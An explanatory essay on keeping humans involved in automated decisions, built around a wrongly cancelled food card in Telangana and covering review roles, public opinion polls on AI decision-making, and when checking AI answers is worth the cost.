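# Keeping humans in automated decisions: what the public wants, what it protects and what it costs

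## What people ask for when they ask for a human

Public agencies, employers, banks and hospitals use software to decide such things as whether a family gets a benefit, who gets a job interview and what a loan will cost. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely settles, using either fixed rules or a model that has learned from data. As these systems have spread, the demand that a human stay involved has grown. That demand covers several different things, and an arrangement that provides one may not provide the others. A benefit claim from southern India shows how they differ.

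### A refused food card

Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad, the capital of Telangana state, peels garlic for a living. Her family was officially classed as poor, so it could buy up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram, when the market price was about 40. *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (Pulitzer Center, 2024) reports that the state cancelled her food card in 2016, left her renewal application undecided for four years, and rejected it in 2021 because its records listed the family as owning a car. The state's software, Samagra Vedika, had wrongly matched her husband, Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali.

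Samagra Vedika joins records from as many as 30 government databases, in which the same person's name may be spelled several ways. It uses a technique called entity resolution (Amnesty International, 2024). The software cleans the records and discards pairs that clearly do not match. It then scores the remaining pairs on how likely they are to refer to one person, using details such as name, address and date of birth, and groups the records that score high enough. If the combined profile breaks a rule of the scheme, such as the rule against owning a four-wheeler, the software tags the claimant as ineligible. In Bee's case, the software applied the rule about cars as written, but to the wrong man.

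Officials ruled on claims in this process. They had to consult the software first, but could overrule it if they gave reasons and evidence. Nobody visited the house. With help from a local non-profit, Bee found the car's registration number and traced its real owner. The officials agreed that the software was wrong, then refused her again, saying the family earned too much. The reporters found that this was untrue. She was still waiting in January 2024.

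It is hard to say how many others were in her position. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered field checks of all the cancelled cards and told the state to deal quickly with card holders' complaints, as Deccan Herald reported in *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards*. The Pulitzer Center counted about 1.9 million cancelled cards, while the headline's 21 lakh is 2.1 million. By July the state had processed 205,734 applications for a second look and approved 15,471 of them, or 7.5 percent, so those households got a different answer once somebody checked. The 7.5 percent is not the software's error rate, because some wrongly excluded families will never have applied and some approvals may have had other causes.

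People in the case wanted three things. Bee wanted to see the record against her and check whether it was true, which she eventually did by tracing the car. She also wanted a person to look at her situation: "If the officials came to my house, perhaps they would also see that." Other people wanted a say over whether and how the state uses such software at all. The activist S. Q. Masood took the mass cancellations to court. Reporters requested the source code, but the state refused because the company that built the system had rights over it. Amnesty International tried to audit the software but could not finish because it lacked access. Wanting a say is a matter of self-determination, people's power to direct their own lives and, together, the rules and systems they live under.

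A government could grant any one of these without the others. It could print the matched car's registration number on every refusal letter but have no staff to read the replies. It could send an official to every door while keeping the matching rules secret. Or it could win a vote on the system and then run it without anyone reviewing individual cases.

### The machine as middleman

Disintermediation usually means cutting out a human middleman. Bankers first used the word to describe savers withdrawing money from banks to invest it directly. *Predatory Disintermediation*, a column in Communications of the ACM, opens with a 1994 dictionary entry that still gives this meaning. The language site World Wide Words records that the term spread to insurance brokers, share brokers and travel agents, whose customers could now buy by telephone or online.

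Disintermediation here means removing, or looking past, an automated system that stands between people and information or a decision. Someone who opens a court judgment instead of trusting a chatbot's summary of it does this on a small scale, as Bee did when she went from the tag "car owner" to the actual car.

A human reviewer is an intermediary too, so the wish for one seems to conflict with the wish to check, which removes a layer. Telangana defends its software as a way to get rid of human middlemen. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's information technology department, told the reporters that in-person verification had been "based on the discretion of officials, opaque and misused and led to corruption". To a family that had faced a corrupt official, the software could look like disintermediation in the old sense. Masood remembers the same officials more kindly, saying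 that people with a grievance could go to them and get answers, but that now "the officials just don't know".

The value of adding a person depends largely on what that person does. An official who visits the house brings the decision closer to the facts, while one who reads the tag off a screen and passes it on only adds a step. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this go-between an interface role and point out that such a person may seem to take part in the decision without doing so, which can make the result easier to accept. Some claimants may still reasonably prefer speaking to someone over filling in a form. But speaking to a person helps them check the decision only if that person can look beyond the system's output on their behalf.

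### Where a person can stand

A person can hold at least six positions around an automated decision. The table sets each of them in the food-card case.

| Position | In the food-card case | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | An official visits, reads the family's papers and rules on the claim | The claim waits |
| Deciding with machine advice | The official looks at the software's match and weighs it against other evidence | The claim waits |
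| Approving each machine decision | The software produces a refusal, which takes effect when an official signs it | The refusal waits |
| Watching and stepping in | The software cancels cards by itself; an official monitors the cancellations and can stop one | The cancellation goes ahead |
| Hearing appeals | Bee brings her proof after the refusal, and an official looks again | The refusal stands |
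| Setting the rules | Legislators or ministers decide whether a car disqualifies a family, how close a match must be, and whether to use software at all | The software runs on under the old rules |

On paper, Telangana's officials decided with machine advice. In practice, on the reporters' account, they were closer to approving what the software produced.

Engineers and lawyers use two phrases for the middle of this table. With a human in the loop, a person must act before each decision takes effect, which covers both the official who takes advice and the one who signs. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the first to a gate, which lets nothing through until someone opens it, and the second to a switch on a process that keeps running unless someone uses it. A gate protects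 a family that already has a card, because the card stays in force if the official does nothing, but it doesn't help a family that is applying, as Bee found during the four years her renewal sat in an office.

Usage is looser than those definitions suggest. Crootof and colleagues count anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as in the loop, including people whom others would place on the loop. They also use the example of a lift to show that the label depends on where one draws the loop. If the task is moving the car up and down, no human is involved, but if it includes choosing the floor, the passenger does most of the deciding. Similarly, in the Telangana case, an official is in the loop if it is drawn around the ruling on Bee's claim, but nobody is if it is drawn around the step where Syed Ali was mistaken for Syed Hyder Ali.

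People who set the rules for an automated system may never see an individual case. Baum and Laux still count setting the rules as human involvement in a running system if those people can see how the system behaves and revise the rules. If nobody can revise them, Baum and Laux consider setting them to be only design.

The order of the steps can matter as much as the position. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2026) describes how Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs, compared Child Benefit claims with airline data to find parents who had moved abroad. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records for signs of continuing British employment before anyone contacted a claimant, which removed 12 percent of the matches. For the wider rollout in August 2025, the authority had only temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated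 for them and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. The auditors estimate that 38 percent of the matches investigated in that rollout were ineligible claimants, while 59 percent were confirmed as eligible or dropped out because of payroll checks. The pilot's figures were 54 and 46 percent, though other changes to the process make the comparison rough. Staff were available throughout the rollout and took more than 22,500 calls, but for many families nobody looked at the case until after payments had stopped. When the authority began again in March 2026, it restored the early check and gave people a month to reply before suspending payments.

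### The reviewer and the decision subject

The official in these examples is the reviewer, the person who checks, approves or can change what the system decides. Bee is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The "human involvement" promised in policies often means the reviewer's involvement, but people who hear the promise may well think it means their own.

Giving a reviewer power does not necessarily give the decision subject any. Telangana let its officials override the system, meaning depart from its recommendation, but Bee could not make them do so. The rule even worked against her, because officials had to supply reasons and evidence only when they departed from the recommendation. Her own option was to appeal, meaning to ask for a person to look again after the decision, and she had to gather the evidence for that herself.

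One way to give Bee some power directly would be to make the decision contestable. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines this narrowly: the person concerned, assumed to be a layperson, must receive information that would support a demand to have the decision withdrawn. By that standard the state owed Bee the registration number. She did get hold of it, but her demand still failed. An older and wider definition, from Alfrink and colleagues, also requires that a human be able to intervene. Bee's case suggests that this definition is closer to what people need, but that it should also require somebody to answer them.

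Some evidence suggests that people distinguish between being able to contest a decision and having a human oversee it. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites an earlier study which found that the chance to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, but found no evidence that human oversight did. This is only one study, and it measured only perceptions, but it fits the distinction between a right that decision subjects hold themselves and oversight that someone else carries out.

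### Review in fact and review on paper

A reviewer with the formal power to change a decision may not use it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Effective review is done by someone with the information, time, authority and motive to change a wrong decision. Nominal review is formally in place but almost never changes an outcome, whatever the merits of the case.

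Poland had something close to nominal review between 2014 and 2019, when its employment offices used software to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. It also reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. Even without automation bias, an adviser could therefore recognise that a category was wrong and leave it unchanged.

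The rate at which reviewers agree with a system does not by itself show whether their review is nominal. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. But if the system is usually right, officers who check carefully will also agree with it most of the time. The cases where the system is wrong are better evidence of whether officers are checking.

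Bee's case was an example, and the officials' reasons for refusing her are unclear. At first they may have trusted the match too readily. The Reporters' Collective, in *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*, attributes her exclusion to authorities who favoured the algorithm over her. But automation bias cannot explain the second refusal, because by then the officials had accepted that the match was false. Masood's explanation is that the government wanted to remove as many people from the lists as possible. If so, training officials to question software would not have got Bee her rice.

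Any proposal to put a person into an automated decision system has to address whether the human improves outcomes and, if not, whether there is another good reason to have one. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human might fill, and several have little to do with accuracy, such as giving reasons, respecting the dignity of the person affected, being answerable for the result, slowing the system down, and even preserving a job. A legislator might knowingly accept more errors for the sake of one of these. Crootof and colleagues complain that legislators seldom specify which role they have in mind, and until they do, nobody can tell whether the human is filling it.

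## How many people want this, and how firmly

Bee wanted an official to come and look at her situation, and opinion polls suggest most people would want something similar. In American polls from 2026, only a small minority would let AI decide alone about someone's job, loan or insurance claim. But pollsters rarely mention what a human would cost. Support for the human is much weaker when researchers attach a price, or let people choose between a human and a faster or more accurate machine.

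### What people tell pollsters

*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports the summer 2026 results of the National AI Opinion Monitor, a survey project led by researchers at Rutgers University. Fewer than one in ten Americans would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or who goes first for a medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45 to 54 percent would not let AI play any part. Many of the others would let AI help as long as it did not make the final decision, including 34 percent for hiring and 26 percent for parole. People who want a human to decide therefore disagree about whether AI should advise that person, and in this survey more of them want no AI at all.

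A legal right to interact with a human is popular too. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University designed a poll on it in spring 2026, and The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports that support ranged from 73 percent for government to 79 percent for medical and mental health care. Support was also 79 percent for cases in which an AI "decides against you", which was Bee's situation. These figures vary so little between settings that respondents may have been endorsing a general principle more than weighing each case. The right is also modest, since an official who reads a refusal off a screen would satisfy it.

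Answers vary much more when pollsters ask about particular tasks. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a survey by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, in which 60 percent of adults were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30 percent were comfortable. The news report *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) gives figures for single tasks. For translating health information, 52 percent accepted AI with human review, 26 percent accepted it without review, and 12 percent opposed it. For deciding insurance claims, only 5 percent accepted AI on its own, and 46 percent wanted no AI at all.

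Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, reports a Gallup poll in which patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than doctors and other providers assumed, and human oversight did the most to win them over.

Pew also asked about the other two wishes in Bee's case, to see what is going on and to have a say in it. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72 percent thought it extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about using AI, and that 53 percent felt they had little or no say over whether a provider used it. Pew then had respondents choose which of two statements came closer to their view (exact wording in Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). On the use of AI in their health care, 63 percent chose "I’d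 like more say", while 21 percent were comfortable with the say they had. Few people would turn down more say if they gave up nothing for it, so the 63 percent shows that the wish is common but doesn't measure its strength.

*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll, tested whether people still want a human when the human is less accurate. It asked them to suppose it were proven that an AI tool reads medical scans more accurately than a human does. Even then, 81 percent preferred to rely on both together, 14 percent on a human alone and 3 percent on AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, reads this as a lack of trust in AI. A more charitable reading is that people expect a human and an AI together to catch more than either would alone. The pollsters did not specify whether the tool was also more accurate than the two together, so only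 the 14 percent who wanted a human alone clearly chose the less accurate reader.

Some people raise the subject without a pollster suggesting it. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had Claude interview 80,508 of its users. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 21.9 percent voiced a worry about autonomy and agency when Claude asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against what they valued. Only unreliability (26.7 percent) and jobs and the economy (22.3 percent) came up more often. The figure for autonomy and agency is much lower than those in the polls partly because Claude didn't ask these users whether they wanted a human involved.

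Anthropic's category is also broad, covering AI making decisions without oversight, people becoming passive and people having AI forced on them. One published example is a student in Japan who felt that Claude, rather than the student, was drawing the line between them. That is a worry about self-determination that a human reviewer would not address.

These surveys differ in how they found their respondents:

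| Survey | Dates | Respondents | How they came to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers | 5 July to 1 August 2026 | 5,154 US adults | Online sample with quotas, not drawn at random |
| Johns Hopkins, in The Independent | 29 April to 4 May 2026 | 2,122 US adults | Online recruitment, in English only |
| Pew Research Center | 22 to 28 June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | Panel drawn at random from addresses; margin of error 1.8 points |
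| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19 to 23 March 2026 | 1,397 US adults | Random telephone dialling; margin of error 3.3 points |
| Anthropic | One week in December 2025 | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | Open invitation to account holders |

Pew and Quinnipiac select people at random, so they can calculate how far a result is likely to be from the whole population's answer. The Rutgers researchers used volunteers from an online survey market and weighted the answers to match the population on age, education, internet use and other traits. The Johns Hopkins respondents also answered on a browser or phone app, the Daily Caller News Foundation reports. Weighting cannot fully correct for whatever makes people join online surveys. If those who join are more comfortable with computers than other people, these polls may understate how much the public wants a human involved. But the random samples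 also show large majorities against AI acting alone in medicine, so the use of volunteers probably doesn't explain the broad result.

Anthropic's sample is by far the largest and the least representative. Its interviewees had already found Claude useful enough to keep using it. Anthropic also used Claude to conduct the interviews and sort the answers into categories. The interviews covered people's hopes before their worries, which Anthropic acknowledges may have led them to dwell on the positive.

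### Four levels of control in Switzerland

Most polls only let people choose between a human and a machine. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) gave people in Switzerland more options, and asked the same questions before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022, and 1,488 in July and August 2023. A survey company used quotas and weighting to match each sample to the adult population.

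The researchers described seven decisions: identifying fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, making a medical diagnosis, choosing whom to interview for a job, stopping a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. For each, respondents chose which of four levels of human control was the "optimal way" to make the decision, or said they did not know. The percentages here are averages over the seven decisions.

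| Level of control | What it means | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | The system decides independently and automatically | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| AI decision with human oversight | The system decides, but a human always checks and intervenes if necessary | 30.0 | 26.1 |
| AI-assisted human decision | A human decides, with advice from the system | 42.1 | 40.6 |
| Human only | A human decides without any AI | 18.0 | 25.5 |

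In both years, about two-thirds or more of the answers fell in the two middle rows, where people and software share the work. Support for human-only decisions rose by more than seven percentage points, while support for AI decisions with human oversight fell the most. Baumann and colleagues classify that option as having a human on the loop, but its wording leaves unclear whether the decision takes effect before the human has checked it. That difference would matter a good deal to somebody in Bee's position. The list also omits a right to appeal and a vote on the rules, so people who wanted those could not say so.

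The averages hide large differences between decisions. In 2023 about 40 percent wanted only humans involved in the most serious ones, such as releasing a prisoner or stopping a therapy. Only about 3 percent thought it acceptable for AI to stop a therapy without human oversight. Demand for human control also grew in more routine matters like loans and insurance premiums. On a separate question about how acceptable it would be for AI to make each decision, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 24 to 30 percent. Women's acceptance fell significantly for five of the seven decisions, and men's only for loans.

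Baumann and colleagues report an association between the arrival of ChatGPT and the demand for more human control, but they leave the cause open. With only two measurements, nobody can tell whether the demand was already rising before ChatGPT appeared. There was also no comparison group unaffected by the boom, since 96 percent of the second sample had heard of ChatGPT. Swiss newspapers wrote far more about AI during this period, including about its errors and biases, and the researchers think this coverage probably contributed. If so, people may have been reacting to news stories more than to the product. Some may also have had a different technology in mind in 2023 when they read the word "AI", even though both samples were given the same definition.

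More recent American figures are consistent with the Swiss trend. A poll by Ohio State University's medical centre found that 42 percent of respondents were open to AI as part of their care in 2026, down from 52 percent in 2024, according to Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026). Yet Gallup found that between 2023 and 2026 the share of Americans who thought AI did worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for providing medical advice. The surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is loose. But if Americans are becoming less open to AI while thinking somewhat better of its work, doubts about its accuracy cannot fully explain their reluctance.

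### When a human has a price

A poll question about human involvement usually lets people choose a human without giving anything up. In real services, involving a human may mean a higher fee, a longer wait or more mistakes. Researchers can study these trade-offs with a conjoint experiment. They invent services and randomly vary features such as cost, accuracy and the degree of human involvement. Each respondent then chooses between a few of these services or rates them.

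Because each feature varies independently of the others, the researchers can estimate its effect by comparing all the services that have it with all those that don't. In a made-up example, people accept 55 percent of the services with a human check and 50 percent of those without one, so the check raises acceptance by five percentage points. If a lower fee raises it by twelve, the fee matters more, at least over the range of fees tested. Nobody has to state how much they value a human check, so people have less opportunity to give the answer that sounds best.

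*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James, Banducci and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment in Britain on AI that processes applications for immigration visas and parking permits. More human involvement tended to increase acceptance, but cost and accuracy mattered more. Human involvement also did little to make people more forgiving of an inaccurate or expensive system. For parking permits, respondents preferred limited human input to an official with a lot of discretion.

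How features rank in such an experiment depends on the values researchers assign to them. A large gap in accuracy or price will sway more people than a small one. The British result shows that many people will accept less human involvement when they can see what they get in return, but it does not mean that people always care more about cost than about human involvement.

An American study found people even more willing to choose an algorithm. Two law professors, Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch, surveyed about 4,000 people online and summarise the results in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*. They randomly assigned each person to one of four situations: hoping to win a coffee-shop gift card, applying for a bank loan, seeking a place in a clinical trial, or facing a fine in traffic court. They then assigned a human or an algorithm to decide, described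 the cost, speed and accuracy of each and the information each would use, and let the person keep the assigned decision-maker or switch to the other.

Overall, 52.2 percent chose the algorithm. That number partly reflects the mix of prices, speeds and error rates that Bambauer and Risch used, so the comparisons between conditions are more informative. When one option had a high error rate and the other a low one, 74 percent picked the more accurate option, whether it was the human or the algorithm. With no information about accuracy, 65 percent chose the human. Only 26 percent chose an error-prone algorithm over a human of unknown accuracy at the same price, but 42 percent did when the algorithm came at a better price.

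The stakes also mattered, though less than one might expect. For the gift card, 56.4 percent chose the algorithm, while for the traffic fine, 56 percent chose the human. People also tended to keep whichever they started with. Of those who began with an algorithm, 62 percent kept it, and of those who began with a human, 58 percent kept the human. An agency that makes software the default can therefore expect many people to stay with it, but it would be a mistake to assume they all wanted it.

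The two kinds of study seem to conflict most on loans. Fewer than one in ten people in the Rutgers survey would let AI make the final decision on a loan unsupervised, but 58.4 percent of those in Bambauer and Risch's loan scenario chose the algorithm. Part of the gap may come from time and wording, since Bambauer and Risch's experiment predates the current generation of AI and referred to an "algorithm". The gap may also arise because the two questions put people in different roles. The Rutgers researchers asked what AI should be allowed to do to everyone, while Bambauer and Risch told people the terms and asked which decision-maker they would pick for themselves. Someone can consistently choose a quick, cheap algorithm for their own car loan and still want the bank to have people supervising it.

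Bambauer and Risch describe their scenarios as relatively mundane, and none involved anything as serious as prison or the loss of food, so their results are a poor guide to how Bee would have chosen. They also made people choose between a human and an algorithm, but the Swiss answers suggest that most people would like some of both.

### People who already use AI

People who use AI a lot are more willing to let it act alone. In YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30 say they have had an ongoing personal friendship with an AI chatbot*, 52 percent of those who use AI tools at least daily said they would definitely or probably let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase for them without human oversight, compared with 8 percent of people who never use AI. In a May 2026 Morning Consult survey, reported in Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp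 Divide* (2026), 58 percent of daily users had acted on AI's advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere.

People who worry less about AI may use it more, so this does not show that using AI makes people stop wanting a human. Heavy users do not reject safeguards. In the Rutgers survey, 48 percent of daily users said they were worried about AI, and the Johns Hopkins researchers were surprised to find that daily users also wanted regulation.

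Delegating a task to AI also differs from being judged by someone else's AI. A person who lets AI negotiate the price of a car can take the task back and bears the consequences of their own choice, but a parole applicant has no such control over the parole board's software. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the Rutgers researchers, thinks people object to unsupervised decisions that significantly affect lives, however much they use AI themselves.

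Many people who answer these surveys have never knowingly encountered an automated decision. In the Pew survey, only 16 percent said that a provider had used AI in their care, and 46 percent were not sure. Their views could become more or less favorable once they know they have had such a decision, depending on how it turned out.

### What the answers measure

Bambauer and Risch's figures roughly separate wanting a human from being willing to pay for one. When the human and the algorithm offered the same speed and benefits, 38 percent chose the algorithm and 62 percent chose the human. When the algorithm offered a better price at the same speed, 57 percent chose it and 43 percent still chose the human. So about a fifth of people seem to want a human only if it costs nothing extra. The 43 percent figure probably overstates how many would really pay, because some of those people had started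 with a human and just stayed, and all of them were spending imaginary money.

Most of the polls, by comparison, measure how many people want a human involved when that requires no trade-off. They are still useful, because a government that removes the human from a service without making it cheaper, faster or more accurate takes away something most people want and gives them nothing in return. But a majority of 70 or 80 percent does not show how much longer people would wait, or how much more tax they would pay, to keep a person in the process.

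Some of the answers may reflect distrust of the institutions that run the machines more than distrust of the machines themselves. At least half of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in insurance companies, AI companies or the government to handle AI in health care, compared with 25 percent for doctors. People were also least likely to accept AI for deciding insurance claims. Distrust of insurers could explain this, but so could the potential harm, since a wrongly refused claim can hurt a patient in ways that most mistranslations cannot. Quinnipiac found that only 5 percent of Americans thought the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests, while 47 percent thought they did not and 46 percent did not know enough to say.

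The Rutgers researchers found that confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans between late 2024 and August 2026. A Republican president replaced a Democratic one during that period, so some of the reported confidence in AI may reflect confidence in whoever is governing it, though that is only a guess. Majorities in both parties still wanted strict regulation.

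The British experiment provides firmer evidence, because Horvath and colleagues varied whether a private company was involved separately from whether a human was. People were more willing to accept the system when no private company took part. Distrust of companies affects which remedy would help. A patient who suspects an insurer of looking for reasons to refuse claims has little reason to feel safer when one of the insurer's own employees checks the software. An appeal to somebody outside the company would address that suspicion more directly, and in the British experiment the chance to appeal also made people more willing to accept the system.

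## Checking information for oneself

People who distrust an insurer or a ministry may want an outsider to review their case. They may also want to check for themselves, as Bee did when she traced the car that the state's software had assigned to her husband. She was doing direct verification, which means examining the evidence for a claim and judging whether it supports the claim.

Explanations, citations and trust in other people's checks are all easier than verification and can be mistaken for it. The state explained that it had refused Bee because her family owned a car, but the reasons in an explanation can be false. The car's registration number worked as a citation, which points to evidence but proves nothing until somebody follows it up. A newspaper reader who now believes that the car belonged to Syed Hyder Ali is trusting the people who traced it, which may be reasonable, but the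 reader hasn't verified the claim.

Explanations and citations help most when they make information easier to check. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance on AI mainly by doing this. It also cites evidence that AI search engines often link to sources that do not support their statements. A family told only "Our records show a car" has little to check, but a registration number and an owner's name might let them settle the matter in an afternoon.

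### When a check pays

Checking takes time, and many claims are not worth much of it. A check pays when:

chance of an error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of the check

In an invented example, an AI system gives wrong answers 5 percent of the time, a check catches 80 percent of the errors, and acting on a wrong answer costs $40. The check is worth 0.05 × 0.80 × $40, or $1.60, so someone who values their time at $24 an hour should spend no more than four minutes on it. If a wrong answer would cost $4,000, the same check is worth $160, or nearly seven hours of that person's time.

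The rule also gives the error rate above which a check is worthwhile. A ten-minute check costs this person $4, so it is worthwhile only if more than one answer in eight is wrong when $40 is at stake, or more than one in 800 when $4,000 is at stake.

In practice people rarely know the error rate. In *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026) cite an audit of ChatGPT's answers about the 2024 American elections, in which about one in ten verifiable claims was inaccurate. Models have changed a great deal since then, and the rate will vary by subject. It can therefore make sense to check a few less important answers to learn how far to trust the more important ones.

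The chance of catching an error depends on who checks the information. Bee could tell at once that her husband owned no car, though she could not have audited the software's matching scores. How much loss this avoids depends on what happens next, and Bee avoided none because the officials still refused her.

### What people do when they can check

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports what people did rather than what they told pollsters they wanted. It covers 900 American adults who had agreed to install an app that recorded their browsing. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, and about 18 percent of all their searches produced an AI summary. When a page had a summary, they clicked on a source cited in it in 1 percent of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent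 of visits to pages without a summary. They stopped browsing altogether after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

The summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Google showed them more often for long searches and for questions, which people may be able to answer from the results page even without a summary. Pew's researchers reran the March searches in April to see which produced a summary, so some users will have seen something different in March. AI search may also have changed in the more than a year and a half since then.

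Few people open the sources, even though unreliability was the most common worry among the Claude users whom Anthropic interviewed. By the rule above, many people may be right not to check. A wrong answer about the length of a film does almost no harm, so even a ten-second check would be wasted on it. It would be more worrying if people clicked just as rarely when looking up a drug dose or a visa deadline, but these figures do not separate searches by what was at stake. They may also overstate how much people check, because someone can click on a source just to read more.

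The users of AI-Voyager, a tool that answers questions about legislation on AI, had more reason to be careful. Gaikwad and colleagues asked 24 people aged 18 to 24 to imagine that a community organisation needed an accurate, plain-language account of a New York law on hiring software and a North Carolina bill on health chatbots. Each answer came with citations that opened at the relevant passage, and the researchers showed participants beforehand how to open one. Participants rarely used the citations to check an answer, though some used them to find their way around the text. One said that seeing citations "made me trust it more". Another described them as a way to "cross-check and cross-verify the sources", then admitted, "I have not checked the sources here."

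If people trust a tool merely because it gives citations, they might trust one with careless citations almost as much as one with accurate ones. The participants had only nine minutes with the AI for each measure and nothing of their own at stake, so people with a claim pending might check more. Gaikwad and colleagues suggest showing the cited passage beside each statement, so that people check as they read.

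The participants mostly asked how the rules would work in practice, including which jobs the hiring law covered, who would enforce it, and what would happen to chatbot data after a 60-day retention period. One asked whether "artificial intelligence" in the law meant machine learning or ChatGPT. Opening a citation would not have answered many of these questions, because the text of a law may not explain how an agency will apply it.

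Yan and colleagues ran into a similar limit with VoicesView, which summarises what residents have said at city council meetings in Ann Arbor and Seattle and links each statement in a summary to the resident's full comment and to the video. Readers can use the video to check that a speaker said, for instance, that rents had doubled, but not whether rents had doubled or whether any councillor took notice. The researchers asked 72 residents who had tried VoicesView what they would want from a civic AI tool. Fifteen mentioned accurate or well-sourced information, and 14 mentioned the council's decisions and what it did in response to the public. One wrote, "I want to know if public opinion shaped decisions," and another asked which of the sources that speakers cited were credible.

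### The case against checking everything

Wanting to check things for oneself may be irrational past a certain point. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) begins by listing many things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car's carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of his beliefs but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short".

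Hardwig argues that if an expert has done the work needed to establish a fact, and a layperson has good reason to think so, the layperson has good reason to believe the fact. He doesn't count this reason as evidence, because the case for the fact is no stronger after the layperson hears of the expert's work than before. The layperson may be unable to repeat the inquiry, judge its quality or even follow it, but Hardwig still considers the belief rational. Otherwise, he argues, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each of them could verify a smaller share of what was known.

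Checking up on an expert still means relying on others, as when a patient asks other doctors whether a cardiologist is any good. Hardwig concludes that someone who insisted on independence in everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, and that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. Matheson's *Why Think for Yourself?* makes the broader point that for nearly any question, somebody else is in a better position to find the answer.

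This seems right about cardiology, but it fits Bee's case badly. Hardwig's expert has carried out an inquiry, whereas Telangana's officials had not looked into the match and were no better placed than Bee to know whether her husband owned a car. She was not an expert on how the software matched names, but she knew whether it had matched the right man. Many decisions about people depend on facts like this, which the person affected knows better than the agency does. Hardwig allows that people can choose where to be independent, and their own files are a sensible place to start.

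### How many people have to check

Even people who never check a source may benefit from being able to. The argument is that a source anyone can check has a reason to be careful, and everyone else can then rely on it. Book and Sword's *Science as Verified Trust* (2022), a post on a personal blog, gives the example of shoppers, who don't worry that some of their peppercorns are seeds painted black, because people and institutions verify what grocers sell.

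Whether this works depends on how often people check and what happens when they find something. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company saves $2 for each false answer it lets through and loses $1,000 each time somebody exposes one. If a check catches 80 percent of false answers, being careful is more profitable once people check more than one answer in 400. If exposure costs the company only $10, because the reader does nothing further and the company quietly corrects the page, people would have to check more than one in four. Users in Pew's study opened cited sources 1 percent of the time. Even if every click counts as a check, exposure would have to cost more than $250 at that rate to make being careful more profitable.

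A small number of checkers can be enough if they can recognise an error, the source can't predict which claims they will check, and the source suffers consequences when they find an error. In Telangana the officials faced no such consequences, so even if many more families had checked their records, that alone would have given the officials no reason to behave differently.

Relying on checks that nobody carries out is risky, as science shows. Researchers can in principle repeat each other's experiments, but Works in Progress' *How trust undermines science* points to inept and obvious fraud in major papers that went undiscovered for a long time. The possibility that someone might repeat the work evidently did not deter those responsible.

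Too few people check information, partly because each checker gets only a small part of the benefit. In the earlier example, a check was worth $1.60 to a reader who stood to lose $40. If 1,000 readers stand to lose the same amount and the checker can warn them all, the check is worth $1,600, but the checker's own share is still $1.60. So it makes sense to pay inspectors, auditors or reporters to check on everyone's behalf.

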